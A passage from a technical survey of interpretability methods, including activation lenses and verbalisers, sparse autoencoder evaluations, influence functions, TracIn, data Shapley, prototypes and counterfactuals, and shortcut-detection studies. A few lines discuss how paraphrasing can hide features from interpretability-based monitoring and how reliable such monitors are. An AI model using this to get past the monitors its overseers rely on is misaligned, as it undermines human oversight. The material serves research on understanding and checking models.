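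In the four-pixel model, the corresponding average is the gradient of f in the hidden layer, (1, 1). A lens based on it computes h1 + h2, which is 1 on both lines, so it finds the "vertical line" direction that the one-feature autoencoder did not learn. The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so it would miss which side the line is on, because that has no effect.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens directions affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, reports. They told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens direction for its item with the direction for another item, such as "soccer" with "rugby". The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

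They then computed a vector for each concept from the model's average activations and split it into a mixture of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The mixture accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but exchanging it still worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for exchanging the remainder at the same magnitude. Some effect was expected because the lens is defined by effects on output tokens, but the contrast with the much larger remainder is good evidence that these directions control such reports. They are far from a full description of the activations, since the lens directions active at any one time together account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer. The basic lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

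Activation verbalisers give longer descriptions. *Activation Oracles*, for example, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, which replace placeholder tokens in the prompt. The training questions have known answers, such as which tokens came before or after the activation. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate images.

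Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do not use such answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in text, and a second reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the intermediate representation is text rather than a list of features. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

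This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the group first trained both models on summaries of the input and then penalised the describing model for drifting too far. The descriptions still contain false claims, such as the name of a king the input never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such claims does not fall with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false details usually fit the general theme and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

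They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

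A verbaliser can also give correct answers without revealing anything about the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. It compared two methods with a model that saw only the original text and the question. The methods were LIT, a trained verbaliser, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt.

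| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT did better than the text-only model on a few tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport with Llama (0.84 against 0.76), but not on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text matched LIT's performance on most of the tasks, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the text and using its own knowledge. When they gave the verbaliser different knowledge from the model whose activations it read, it often answered from its own knowledge.

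Natural language autoencoders may have a similar problem, though these experiments did not include them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that publicly released ones mostly summarise their input. Another model's reconstructor could still use their descriptions, with a performance loss equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Descriptions that work for two different models are probably largely about the text both have read.

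### Random networks and random directions

Heap and colleagues applied the idea behind the saliency randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. In some versions, the random weights matched the mean and variance of the trained ones. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each word's embedding (the numbers that represent it) with new random numbers each time the word appeared, so no word had a consistent meaning.

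For each autoencoder, the group labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the control's scores, which were near chance. The difference between trained and random models was clearer for the smallest models. An automatic label can therefore score well even if the network has learned nothing.

The features differed, however. In every layer of the random models, a typical feature responded to one or a few specific tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. A label such as "the word *bank*" is easy to write and score, and a random network can keep words distinct without representing their meanings. The experiment is strong evidence against using label scores alone to show that a feature is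 learned, but it does not show that features in trained models are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known features of which about 20 were active at a time. The autoencoders had the same number of features and the correct sparsity. A true feature counted as found if an autoencoder feature matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance but found only three features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features, and the other three designs found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most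 common.

The true features of real language models are unknown, so the group compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines. One kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, another kept the encoder's weights random, and a third let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at or above 0.8.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
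|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines learned more than the name "random" suggests, because only one part of each was random and training could adapt the rest. A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The comparison still shows that an autoencoder can score well on all four measures without finding the right directions.

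AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, tests the practical value of the features by measuring how well a method detects named concepts in text and steers a language model towards them. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. One of the best detection methods subtracted the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Barez and colleagues add that PCA did worse than autoencoders on both tasks.

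AxBench's tasks favour methods that are given the concept in advance, whereas autoencoders are meant to find concepts nobody has named. Its results are therefore a good reason to use labelled examples when the concept is known, but they provide much less evidence about how well autoencoders discover new ones.

### Features after a paraphrase

If a feature represents meaning, it should usually stay active when somebody rephrases the sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five families of language models. They made minor paraphrases by replacing one word with a dictionary synonym, and major ones by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing, using the same overlap measure as network dissection. The table gives the average over layers.

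| Model | Autoencoder, minor | Autoencoder, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

An overlap of 0.67 means that 16 of the 20 features stayed in the list, and 0.37 means about 11 did. The falls of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise match only the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder. The other models did better, but all of them lost many features after a major paraphrase. The true worst-case overlap could be even lower, because the search may have missed paraphrases that change more features.

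The features may not be at fault. Ladner and Althoff point out that the model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of minor paraphrases, so some of its internal features presumably should have changed too. A synonym can also have the wrong meaning in context, and a feature for a specific word should switch off when that word disappears. A fairer test would use only paraphrases that leave the model's output the same. Even so, rewording is likely to hide some features from anyone who monitors a model by watching a few labelled ones.

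### Causal tests, better training and narrower claims

One response to these results is to judge features by intervening on them instead of by reconstruction or label scores. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether erasing a feature removes the corresponding behaviour (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether its effects match its concept and nothing else (specificity). Suppose the "left line" feature is labelled "vertical line". Activating it on the diagonal image raises the output from 0 to 1, so it passes the sufficiency test. Erasing it doesn't change the output for the right line, so it fails the necessity test and the label is too broad.

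Causal tests need random baselines as well. Korznikov and colleagues found that the baseline scored as high on targeted edits as the fully trained autoencoder. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing that it is one of the network's own features, since many nearby directions will have a similar effect.

Another reply is to train better dictionaries. TopK's success on the simpler artificial data shows that a dictionary's design can matter a great deal. Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to stay accurate on altered inputs, which reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90% and left an average of only 13.9 features active. But they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features under every alteration they considered. They attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself, which a better autoencoder cannot fix.

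Researchers can also change the language model to suit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes the two together and keeps the feature directions perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description in terms of features. This addresses the problem that many dictionaries fit equally well, but the explanation applies to the altered model, not the original.

The easiest remedy is to claim less. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximation rather than the model's true features, and to report how many features are inactive, duplicated or unstable across training runs. For the four-pixel model, one such claim is that "left line" and "right line" together reconstruct the hidden values exactly, and that erasing "left line" lowers the output by 1 on every image with a complete left column.

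## Explaining with training examples, prototypes and counterfactuals

A dictionary of features describes what a trained network computes, but not which data led it to compute that. Data points can answer this question and two others that people easily confuse with it:

- Which training data caused this output?
- Which other cases does the model treat as alike?
- What nearby input would have given a different output?

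For the X-ray with the chest drain, the three answers could be an old X-ray that strongly affected training, another patient's X-ray with similar activations, and the same X-ray with the drain painted out.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows that the training examples most similar to an input can differ from those that most influenced the prediction. The paper compares two classifiers that both recognised the same photograph of a fish. In the first, which worked directly on pixels, the training images closest to the photograph had the most influence, and the fish among them mostly helped. In the second, an Inception network with a retrained last layer, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs, which a search for similar images would have missed.

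### Removing a training example

The four-pixel model has no training data because its weights were set by hand. To give it some, we can keep the hidden layer and relearn the two output weights, so that the output is w1h1 + w2h2. The training set contains two copies of the left line and two of the right line, each with a target output of 1. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

½ Σ (1 − output)² + ½ (w1² + w2²)

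The second term is a penalty of strength 1 that pulls the weights towards zero. Only the right lines activate h2, so the best w2 satisfies 2(1 − w2) = w2, which gives w2 = 2/3. By symmetry, w1 is also 2/3, and the refitted model outputs 2/3 for both lines.

Leave-one-out removes one training example, retrains the model and records the change in output. Removing one of the two right lines lowers w2 to 1/2 and the right-line output by 1/6. Removing a left line doesn't change the right-line output. Removing both right lines lowers w2 to 0 and the output by 2/3, four times the effect of removing one. Each copy largely makes up for the loss of the other, which is why Garima and colleagues consider leave-one-out a poor measure for datasets with duplicates or near duplicates.

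### Influence functions

Retraining a large network once for every example would take far too long. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result from the trained model. Koh and Liang derive the formula as follows:

1. Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise R(θ), the average training loss over n examples (including any penalty). At the minimum, the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero.
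2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new weights minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on z, so at the new weights ∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0.
3. Let Δ be the difference between the new weights and θ̂. Approximating both gradients by straight lines around θ̂ gives ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0. Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how quickly its gradient changes.
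4. The first term is zero, and the last is the product of two small quantities, so we can drop it. This leaves Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the output gives

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

In the ridge example, n is 4, and the entry of H for w2 is 3/4, which comes from two right lines and the penalty. The gradient of the loss on a right line is −(1 − 2/3) = −1/3. The estimated change is therefore 1/4 × 4/3 × (−1/3) = −1/9, whereas retraining gave −1/6.

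The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full training set, but removing a right line also removes a third of the curvature for w2. This third is called the example's leverage. Dividing the estimate of 1/9 by 1 − 1/3 gives exactly 1/6.

The error grows for larger groups. Adding the estimates for both right lines gives 2/9, a third of the true fall of 2/3. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes a second-order correction by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues that allows for interactions between examples. It raises the estimate in the ridge example only to 10/27, and Basu and colleagues thought it was probably impractical for deep networks. Sums of individual influences can still be good enough to rank groups, as Koh found in later work with other colleagues.

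Under the formula, a training example is influential only if its loss gradient is large, which favours outliers and mislabelled examples, and few other examples constrain the same weights. The formula can therefore give unexpected results, such as a handwritten 7 that made a model less confident about another 7.

The sign of a score depends on the convention. Koh and Liang's main formula gives the change in loss when an example gets more weight, so a negative value means that the example helped. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, uses the opposite convention and gives a positive score to an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence.

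### Following the training run

TracIn, which credits each training step's effect to the examples used in it, needs no Hessian. Its practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

score(z, x) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(x, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the size of the training steps around it. The score is positive if a step that reduces the loss on z also tends to reduce the loss on x. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

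Suppose we train w2 from 0 without a penalty, using one right line at a time and a step size of 1/2. The first copy raises w2 to 1/2, and the second raises it to 3/4. The loss on a right line, ½(1 − w2)², falls from 1/2 to 1/8 and then to 1/32. The idealised version of TracIn credits the first copy with 3/8 and the second with only 3/32, although they are identical. The checkpoint version gives both copies equal scores, because their gradients are the same at each set of saved weights.

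Garima and colleagues consider ignoring the order of training examples an improvement, because another training run would use a different order. Zhang and colleagues list identical scores for duplicates as a limitation of leave-one-out and influence functions. Tracing the training path avoids this limitation. Whether the order should affect the scores depends on the question. It matters for the history of one particular network, but a hospital paying two patients for identical records would have no reason to pay one four times as much.

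TracIn can also exaggerate the influence of outliers. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work that attributes this to the outliers' very large gradients.

### Dividing the output among the data

Representer points split the output itself. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network with a squared penalty on its last layer. Where training has converged, the pull of the data exactly balances the penalty, so the last layer's weights are a sum over the training examples. The output for x is then

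f(x) = Σ αᵢ (hᵢ · h)

where h and hᵢ are the activations entering the last layer for x and for training example i, and αᵢ measures how strongly the example's loss still pulls on the output. In the ridge example, αᵢ is the remaining error, 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. For the right-line output, hᵢ · h is 1 for each right line and 0 for each left line. Each right line therefore contributes 1/3, which adds up to the full 2/3.

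Negative contributions can help explain mistakes. When a network misclassified an antelope as a deer, Yeh and colleagues found that the training examples that counted most against "antelope" included pictures of antelopes with other animals, labelled as the other animals.

The method covers only the last layer. Poché and colleagues cite a finding by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang that memorisation does not occur in that layer, which casts doubt on the method's ability to find the relevant examples. The method also needs the penalty during training, although an analyst can refit the last layer of an existing network to imitate the network's outputs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore suggests that the method could count as built in rather than post hoc.

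If Data Shapley uses the right-line output as the payoff, the first right line added raises the payoff by 1/2 and the second raises it by 1/6, so each right line contributes 1/3 on average.

| Score for the right-line output | Each right line | Each left line | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Influence function | 1/9 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Representer points | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Data Shapley | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

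Leave-one-out gives the effect of removing one right line, and the influence function approximates it. The other two methods give shares of the output.

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) usually take the model's performance on test data as the payoff. To save computation, they sample random orders of the training examples and stop adding examples once performance is close to its final value. In one experiment, they searched for wrong labels by inspecting the lowest-valued examples first. Data Shapley found the errors fastest with all three models, while leave-one-out did little better than random inspection with two of them. The values hold only for the learning algorithm, performance measure and dataset used. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes an alternative that averages an example's value over datasets drawn from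 the same source.

### TRAK and a test of predictions

The datamodels described earlier fit a linear model to the results of many retrainings. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) aim for similar accuracy with only a few trained networks. They approximate each network by a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, and use random projection to compress these gradients to fewer dimensions. For this simpler problem, TRAK builds on a known formula for the effect of leaving out one training example in logistic regression, which includes a leverage correction like the one above. It averages the scores over the networks to reduce the effect of chance in training.

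To compare methods, the group introduced the linear datamodeling score. The tester trains models on random subsets of the data, all of the same size, and predicts each model's output by adding up the scores the method assigns to the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. On a standard image task and a language task, TRAK did about as well as datamodels and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. Methods based on influence functions did significantly worse.

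Because the test compares only ranks, it can miss errors in size. In the ridge example, subsets with 0, 1 and 2 right lines give outputs of 0, 1/2 and 2/3, while the influence scores predict 0, 1/9 and 2/9. The nonzero predictions are too small, but the order is correct, so the influence function gets a perfect score.

Another common test is to plant wrong labels and see whether a method finds them. After Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, TracIn put more than 80% of the changed examples in the first fifth of its ranking, whereas influence functions and representer points put less than half of them there. However, the influence functions were computed only for the last layer, because computing the Hessian for the whole network would have taken too much computation. Park and colleagues object that such tests may depend too much on the task. A method could be good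 at finding bad labels but unable to identify the training data that influenced an ordinary prediction.

### Whether influence estimates can be trusted

Koh and Liang found that influence functions closely predicted the effects of retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. Because this network was so small, the result is weak evidence about large ones.

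The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition. According to Poché and colleagues, Basu and co-workers concluded that influence estimates for these networks are fragile and do not match the results of leaving examples out.

Juhan Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates approximate something else, the proximal Bregman response. Barez and colleagues give its definition. Starting from the trained weights θˢ, whether or not they are at a minimum, one looks for the weights θ that minimise

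(average change in the training predictions) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far predictions have moved in a way that depends on the loss function. The last term keeps the weights close to their old values. The solution describes how the existing network would adjust if z counted slightly more or less, while otherwise changing as little as possible. Replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that is always invertible gives the influence formula for this problem, and Bae and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the formula's estimates match the solution well.

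This defends the arithmetic well, but it changes what the estimates mean. Someone debugging an installed X-ray network may well want to know how that network would adjust. But a patient who asks whether the diagnosis would have been the same without her records is asking about retraining, and an estimate that closely matches the Bregman response does not answer her question.

Much of the recent work on influence functions for large language models has tried to make the calculation feasible. Even for a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 10¹² entries. An approximation called K-FAC replaces it with two small matrices that have 2 million entries in total. An improved version, EK-FAC, made influence functions usable on large language models in 2023, and ASTRA (2025) refines its results with less tuning. Barez and colleagues report that approximation errors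 still compound over training, that results vary between training runs, and that memory and computation remain obstacles for the largest models. Another 2025 method addresses the variation between runs by estimating how the data affect the distribution of outputs over many possible runs. This work makes influence easier to compute and better defined, but it provides much weaker evidence that a given document caused a given answer, since checking that directly would require retraining the model.

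OLMoTrace, also from 2025, searches trillions of words of training text for the longest passages that appear word for word in a model's output, without using gradients. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. Barez and colleagues consider it a retrieval tool rather than attribution in the sense of influence functions. It is most useful for finding possible memorisation and least useful when a model has combined many sources.

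### Cases the model treats as alike

The simplest way to find similar cases is to compare inputs, but this describes the data rather than the model. Analysts therefore often compare activations, usually from the last hidden layer, and retrieve the training examples with the smallest distance:

distance(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The table compares some images with the left line, using the original four-pixel model.

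| Image | Pixels that differ | Distance in the hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left line with x2 also lit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All dark | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Right line | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |

The first two images have different activations, although each differs from the left line by one pixel. But in the hidden layer, the left line is closer to the dark image than to the right line, so an analyst looking for other vertical lines would retrieve the wrong image. The model's output is the same for both lines. Which images the model treats as alike therefore depends on the layer and distance the analyst chooses. Poché and colleagues report that no choice has proved best in general. They also warn that a retrieved case can confuse users if the model's prediction for it differs from its prediction for the case being explained.

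Prototypes summarise many cases with a few. One method, ProtoSelect, draws a ball of fixed size around each candidate and chooses a small set of prototypes whose balls leave few examples uncovered and contain few examples of the wrong class. If distance is the number of differing pixels, a ball around the left line that included the right line would include all 16 images, so "vertical line" needs two prototypes, one for each side. Some methods also show criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. If the left line were the only prototype, the right line would be a criticism.

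Most prototypes are chosen without using the model, so they describe the dataset. They become a post hoc explanation if the analyst runs the model on them to look for errors, or selects them by the activations they produce in the model. ProtoPNet compares parts of the input image with learned prototypes as part of its calculation. Training replaces each prototype with the representation of a real image patch, so that users can see the patch it stands for. ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, where the similarity at each node determines which branch to follow.

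Even when the comparison determines the output, people may misunderstand it. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round: a person may think the colour makes them similar when the model is using the shape. The example illustrates the mistake but does not measure how often people make it. Studies in which users find similar cases convincing do not show that users understood the comparison, because a person can be convinced by the wrong similarity. Garima and colleagues judged by eye that TracIn's proponents for handwritten digits looked like the digits being explained, but this does not show that the model relied on the same resemblance. There is therefore little evidence that people see the similarity a prototype is meant to show.

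### Searching for a different output

A counterfactual example is the solution to a search problem. Among the allowed inputs x′, find the one that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

For the left line under the original weights, switching off x1 or x3 changes the output from 1 to 0, but switching on x2 or x4 does not change it. The line therefore has two equally near counterfactuals, and software that shows only one gives the impression that the other pixel matters less. For this reason, Poché and colleagues include diversity among the properties that a set of counterfactuals should have.

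Some of these properties conflict. Suppose pixels can be partly lit, and the aim is to bring the output down to 1/2. Dimming both lit pixels to 3/4 is the nearest solution in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, at 0.35. Dimming just one of them to 1/2 is farther, at 0.5, but easier to describe because only one pixel changes. A bank customer may also need changes she can act on, which rules out a counterfactual in which she is ten years younger.

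Generated counterfactuals can be unrealistic, especially for images. The search may find an adversarial example, in which changes too small to see make the network's output wrong. Searching only real data avoids this, but the nearest counterfactual may be far from the original input. Among the four images in the first table of outputs, the horizontal line and the diagonal are the nearest to the left line that have a different output, and each differs from it in two pixels. The ridge training set contains no counterfactuals, because both kinds of line have the same output.

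The reverse search finds a semi-factual, an input as far as possible from the original that still gives the same output. For the left line under f, the semi-factual is the right line, which shows that the output would be 1 even if the line were on the other side. Under g, which detects only the left column, the semi-factual is the fully lit image. Semi-factuals can therefore distinguish two models that had identical importance maps. Poché and colleagues would also require that a semi-factual not cross the boundary between outputs. That could exclude the right line, since fading one line into the other passes through images with an output of 0.

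### An example has many properties

A data point always has more properties than the one that mattered. The left line, for example, is vertical, lies on the left, has two lit pixels and includes x1. Presenting it as an influential example, a neighbour or a prototype does not show which of these properties mattered. Counterfactuals narrow the possibilities because they change as little as possible, but the image without x1 still does not show whether the model needed that pixel, a left column or any vertical line.

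The same problem arises with real data. Barez and colleagues show training texts that influenced a language model's translation of a passage about playing frisbee with a dog. The texts are about a singer's career, with each English sentence followed by a Chinese one. A reader can guess that the bilingual format mattered and the topic did not, but the scores don't establish this. Ghorbani and Zou had to make a similar guess when data from a health centre in Nottingham had a negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age, and they suggested this was the cause.

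### Marking, contrasting and grouping examples

One reply is to mark the part of the example that matters. Koh and Liang extended their formula to estimate the effect of changing one feature of a training example. They trained a model to predict hospital readmission on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients. Beforehand, they removed all but four children from the data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then made many errors on children. For one such error, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The extended formula showed that the feature marking them as children contributed significantly to this influence. However, this feature already had a name, unlike the pixels of an X-ray.

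For prototype networks, Meike Nauta and colleagues change a property of the image, such as its hue or shape, and measure how much the image's similarity to the prototype falls. This would show whether the similarity depends on being red or being round, but only for properties the analyst has listed.

A second reply is to show contrasting sets, such as proponents with opponents or prototypes with criticisms. If one set contains the left and right lines and the other contains the horizontal line and the diagonal, the reader can rule out "two lit pixels" and "x1 is lit". "The top row matches the bottom row" still fits all four images, but adding the dark image, whose rows match but whose output is 0, rules it out. Each contrast helps only if somebody chooses an image that separates the remaining possibilities.

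The influential examples can also indicate what shared feature the model has learned. In the ridge example, the right lines have no influence on the left-line output because each side has its own weight. If the model had to use one weight for both sides, that weight would be 4/5, and removing any one of the four lines would lower both outputs by 1/20. Someone who saw that all four lines had equal influence could reasonably suspect that the model was using the feature "vertical line".

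The third reply is to score data by concept instead of one example at a time. Removing the group "right lines" lowers the right-line output by 2/3, but the individual leave-one-out scores are only 1/6. For language models, Barez and colleagues describe Concept Influence (2026), which connects training data to concepts represented inside the model, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This could turn a list of documents into a high-level explanation. But it inherits the autoencoder's problems with labels and unstable features, and adding up individual influence scores can badly underestimate the effect of a group.

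## Choosing a kind of explanation: what the comparisons show

Most tests of explanations compare methods of the same kind, such as one heatmap method with another. Choosing between heatmaps, concepts and training examples requires experiments that test them on the same task. Three experiments from 2021 and 2022, all using image classifiers, come close to doing this. One tested whether explanations reveal that a network relies on a shortcut, and the other two tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong predictions.

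### Finding a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds of explanation on networks with shortcuts they had deliberately introduced. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, they added a hospital's tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. Each of these was a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection with the task.

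Each shortcut was confirmed with a spurious score, which is the share of images that switch to the signal's class when the signal is added. The test uses only images that lack the signal and that the network assigns to other classes. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

The group then simulated three situations:

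- A user who knows the signal can inspect an image that contains it. The spurious network's explanation should then match an ideal one that marks only the signal.
- A user who does not know the signal may inspect only images without it. If the spurious and normal networks have similar explanations for these images, the user gets no warning.
- A normal network can cause a false alarm if its explanation of an image with the signal resembles the spurious network's explanation, or the ideal one.

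They compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for plain gradients.

| Heatmaps compared | Hands, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network and ideal, signal present | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
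| Spurious and normal network, signal absent | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Spurious and normal network, signal present | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Normal network and ideal, signal present | 0.56 | 0.76 | – | – |

The heatmaps marked the tag for both the spurious and the normal networks. On the dog images, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. When the spurious signal was a blur, the maps failed even when the tester knew what to look for.

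The results for images without the signal are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps do not reveal the problem, but on their own scale a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the maps did differ. However, a user with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and the maps of two normal networks might differ as much. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that a heatmap of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

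For the hands, the group used TCAV to test the signals and six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine to judge bone age. The scores for the tag and the stripes distinguished spurious networks from normal ones, but the scores for the blur did not. The scores for the anatomical regions did not differ significantly between the two types of network, so an analyst who tested only those regions would probably have noticed nothing wrong. TCAV did produce fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

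Influence functions responded to all three signals, including the blur. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for spurious networks than for normal ones. More of them also belonged to the test image's class, so the spurious networks looked better on a common check based on the idea that good explanations pick images from the same class. The group computed influence on simpler models trained to imitate the networks, so these results depend on how good the imitation was.

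A method that discovers concepts might not require knowing the signal. The group therefore tried the first step of ACE, which cuts images into segments. This step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people judge a model

Explanations could still help people in ways these measures miss, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

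| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped a little even without a warning, since participants who saw them rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one. But that rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, and a model rated 3 could easily end up in use. Participants who saw influential images gave every model a 3, so these images may have made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

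The warning mattered so much because the user has to choose what to inspect with each method. The user must pick a heatmap of an image with the tag, include the tag in the list of concepts, or ask for the training images behind a prediction on a tagged image. Explanations can therefore help confirm a suspicion, but this study is good evidence against relying on them to reveal a problem the user doesn't already suspect.

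Researchers have less need to suspect a particular signal in advance if they use a long list of concepts. Canizales and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts in their vocabulary were relevant to a classifier's behaviour, then looked for explanations that contained irrelevant ones. Many explanations mixed both kinds. This approach can flag a signal nobody suspected, provided it is in the vocabulary, but it may also raise false alarms. One network, VGG, had the least plausible explanations, and the group thinks the cause could be the linear maps their method uses rather than the network's reasoning.

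### Heatmaps against similar images

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge individual predictions. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's score. Others saw the three training images of the predicted class whose activations in the network were closest to the photograph's. As a control, another group saw a map of the most eye-catching object, computed without the network.

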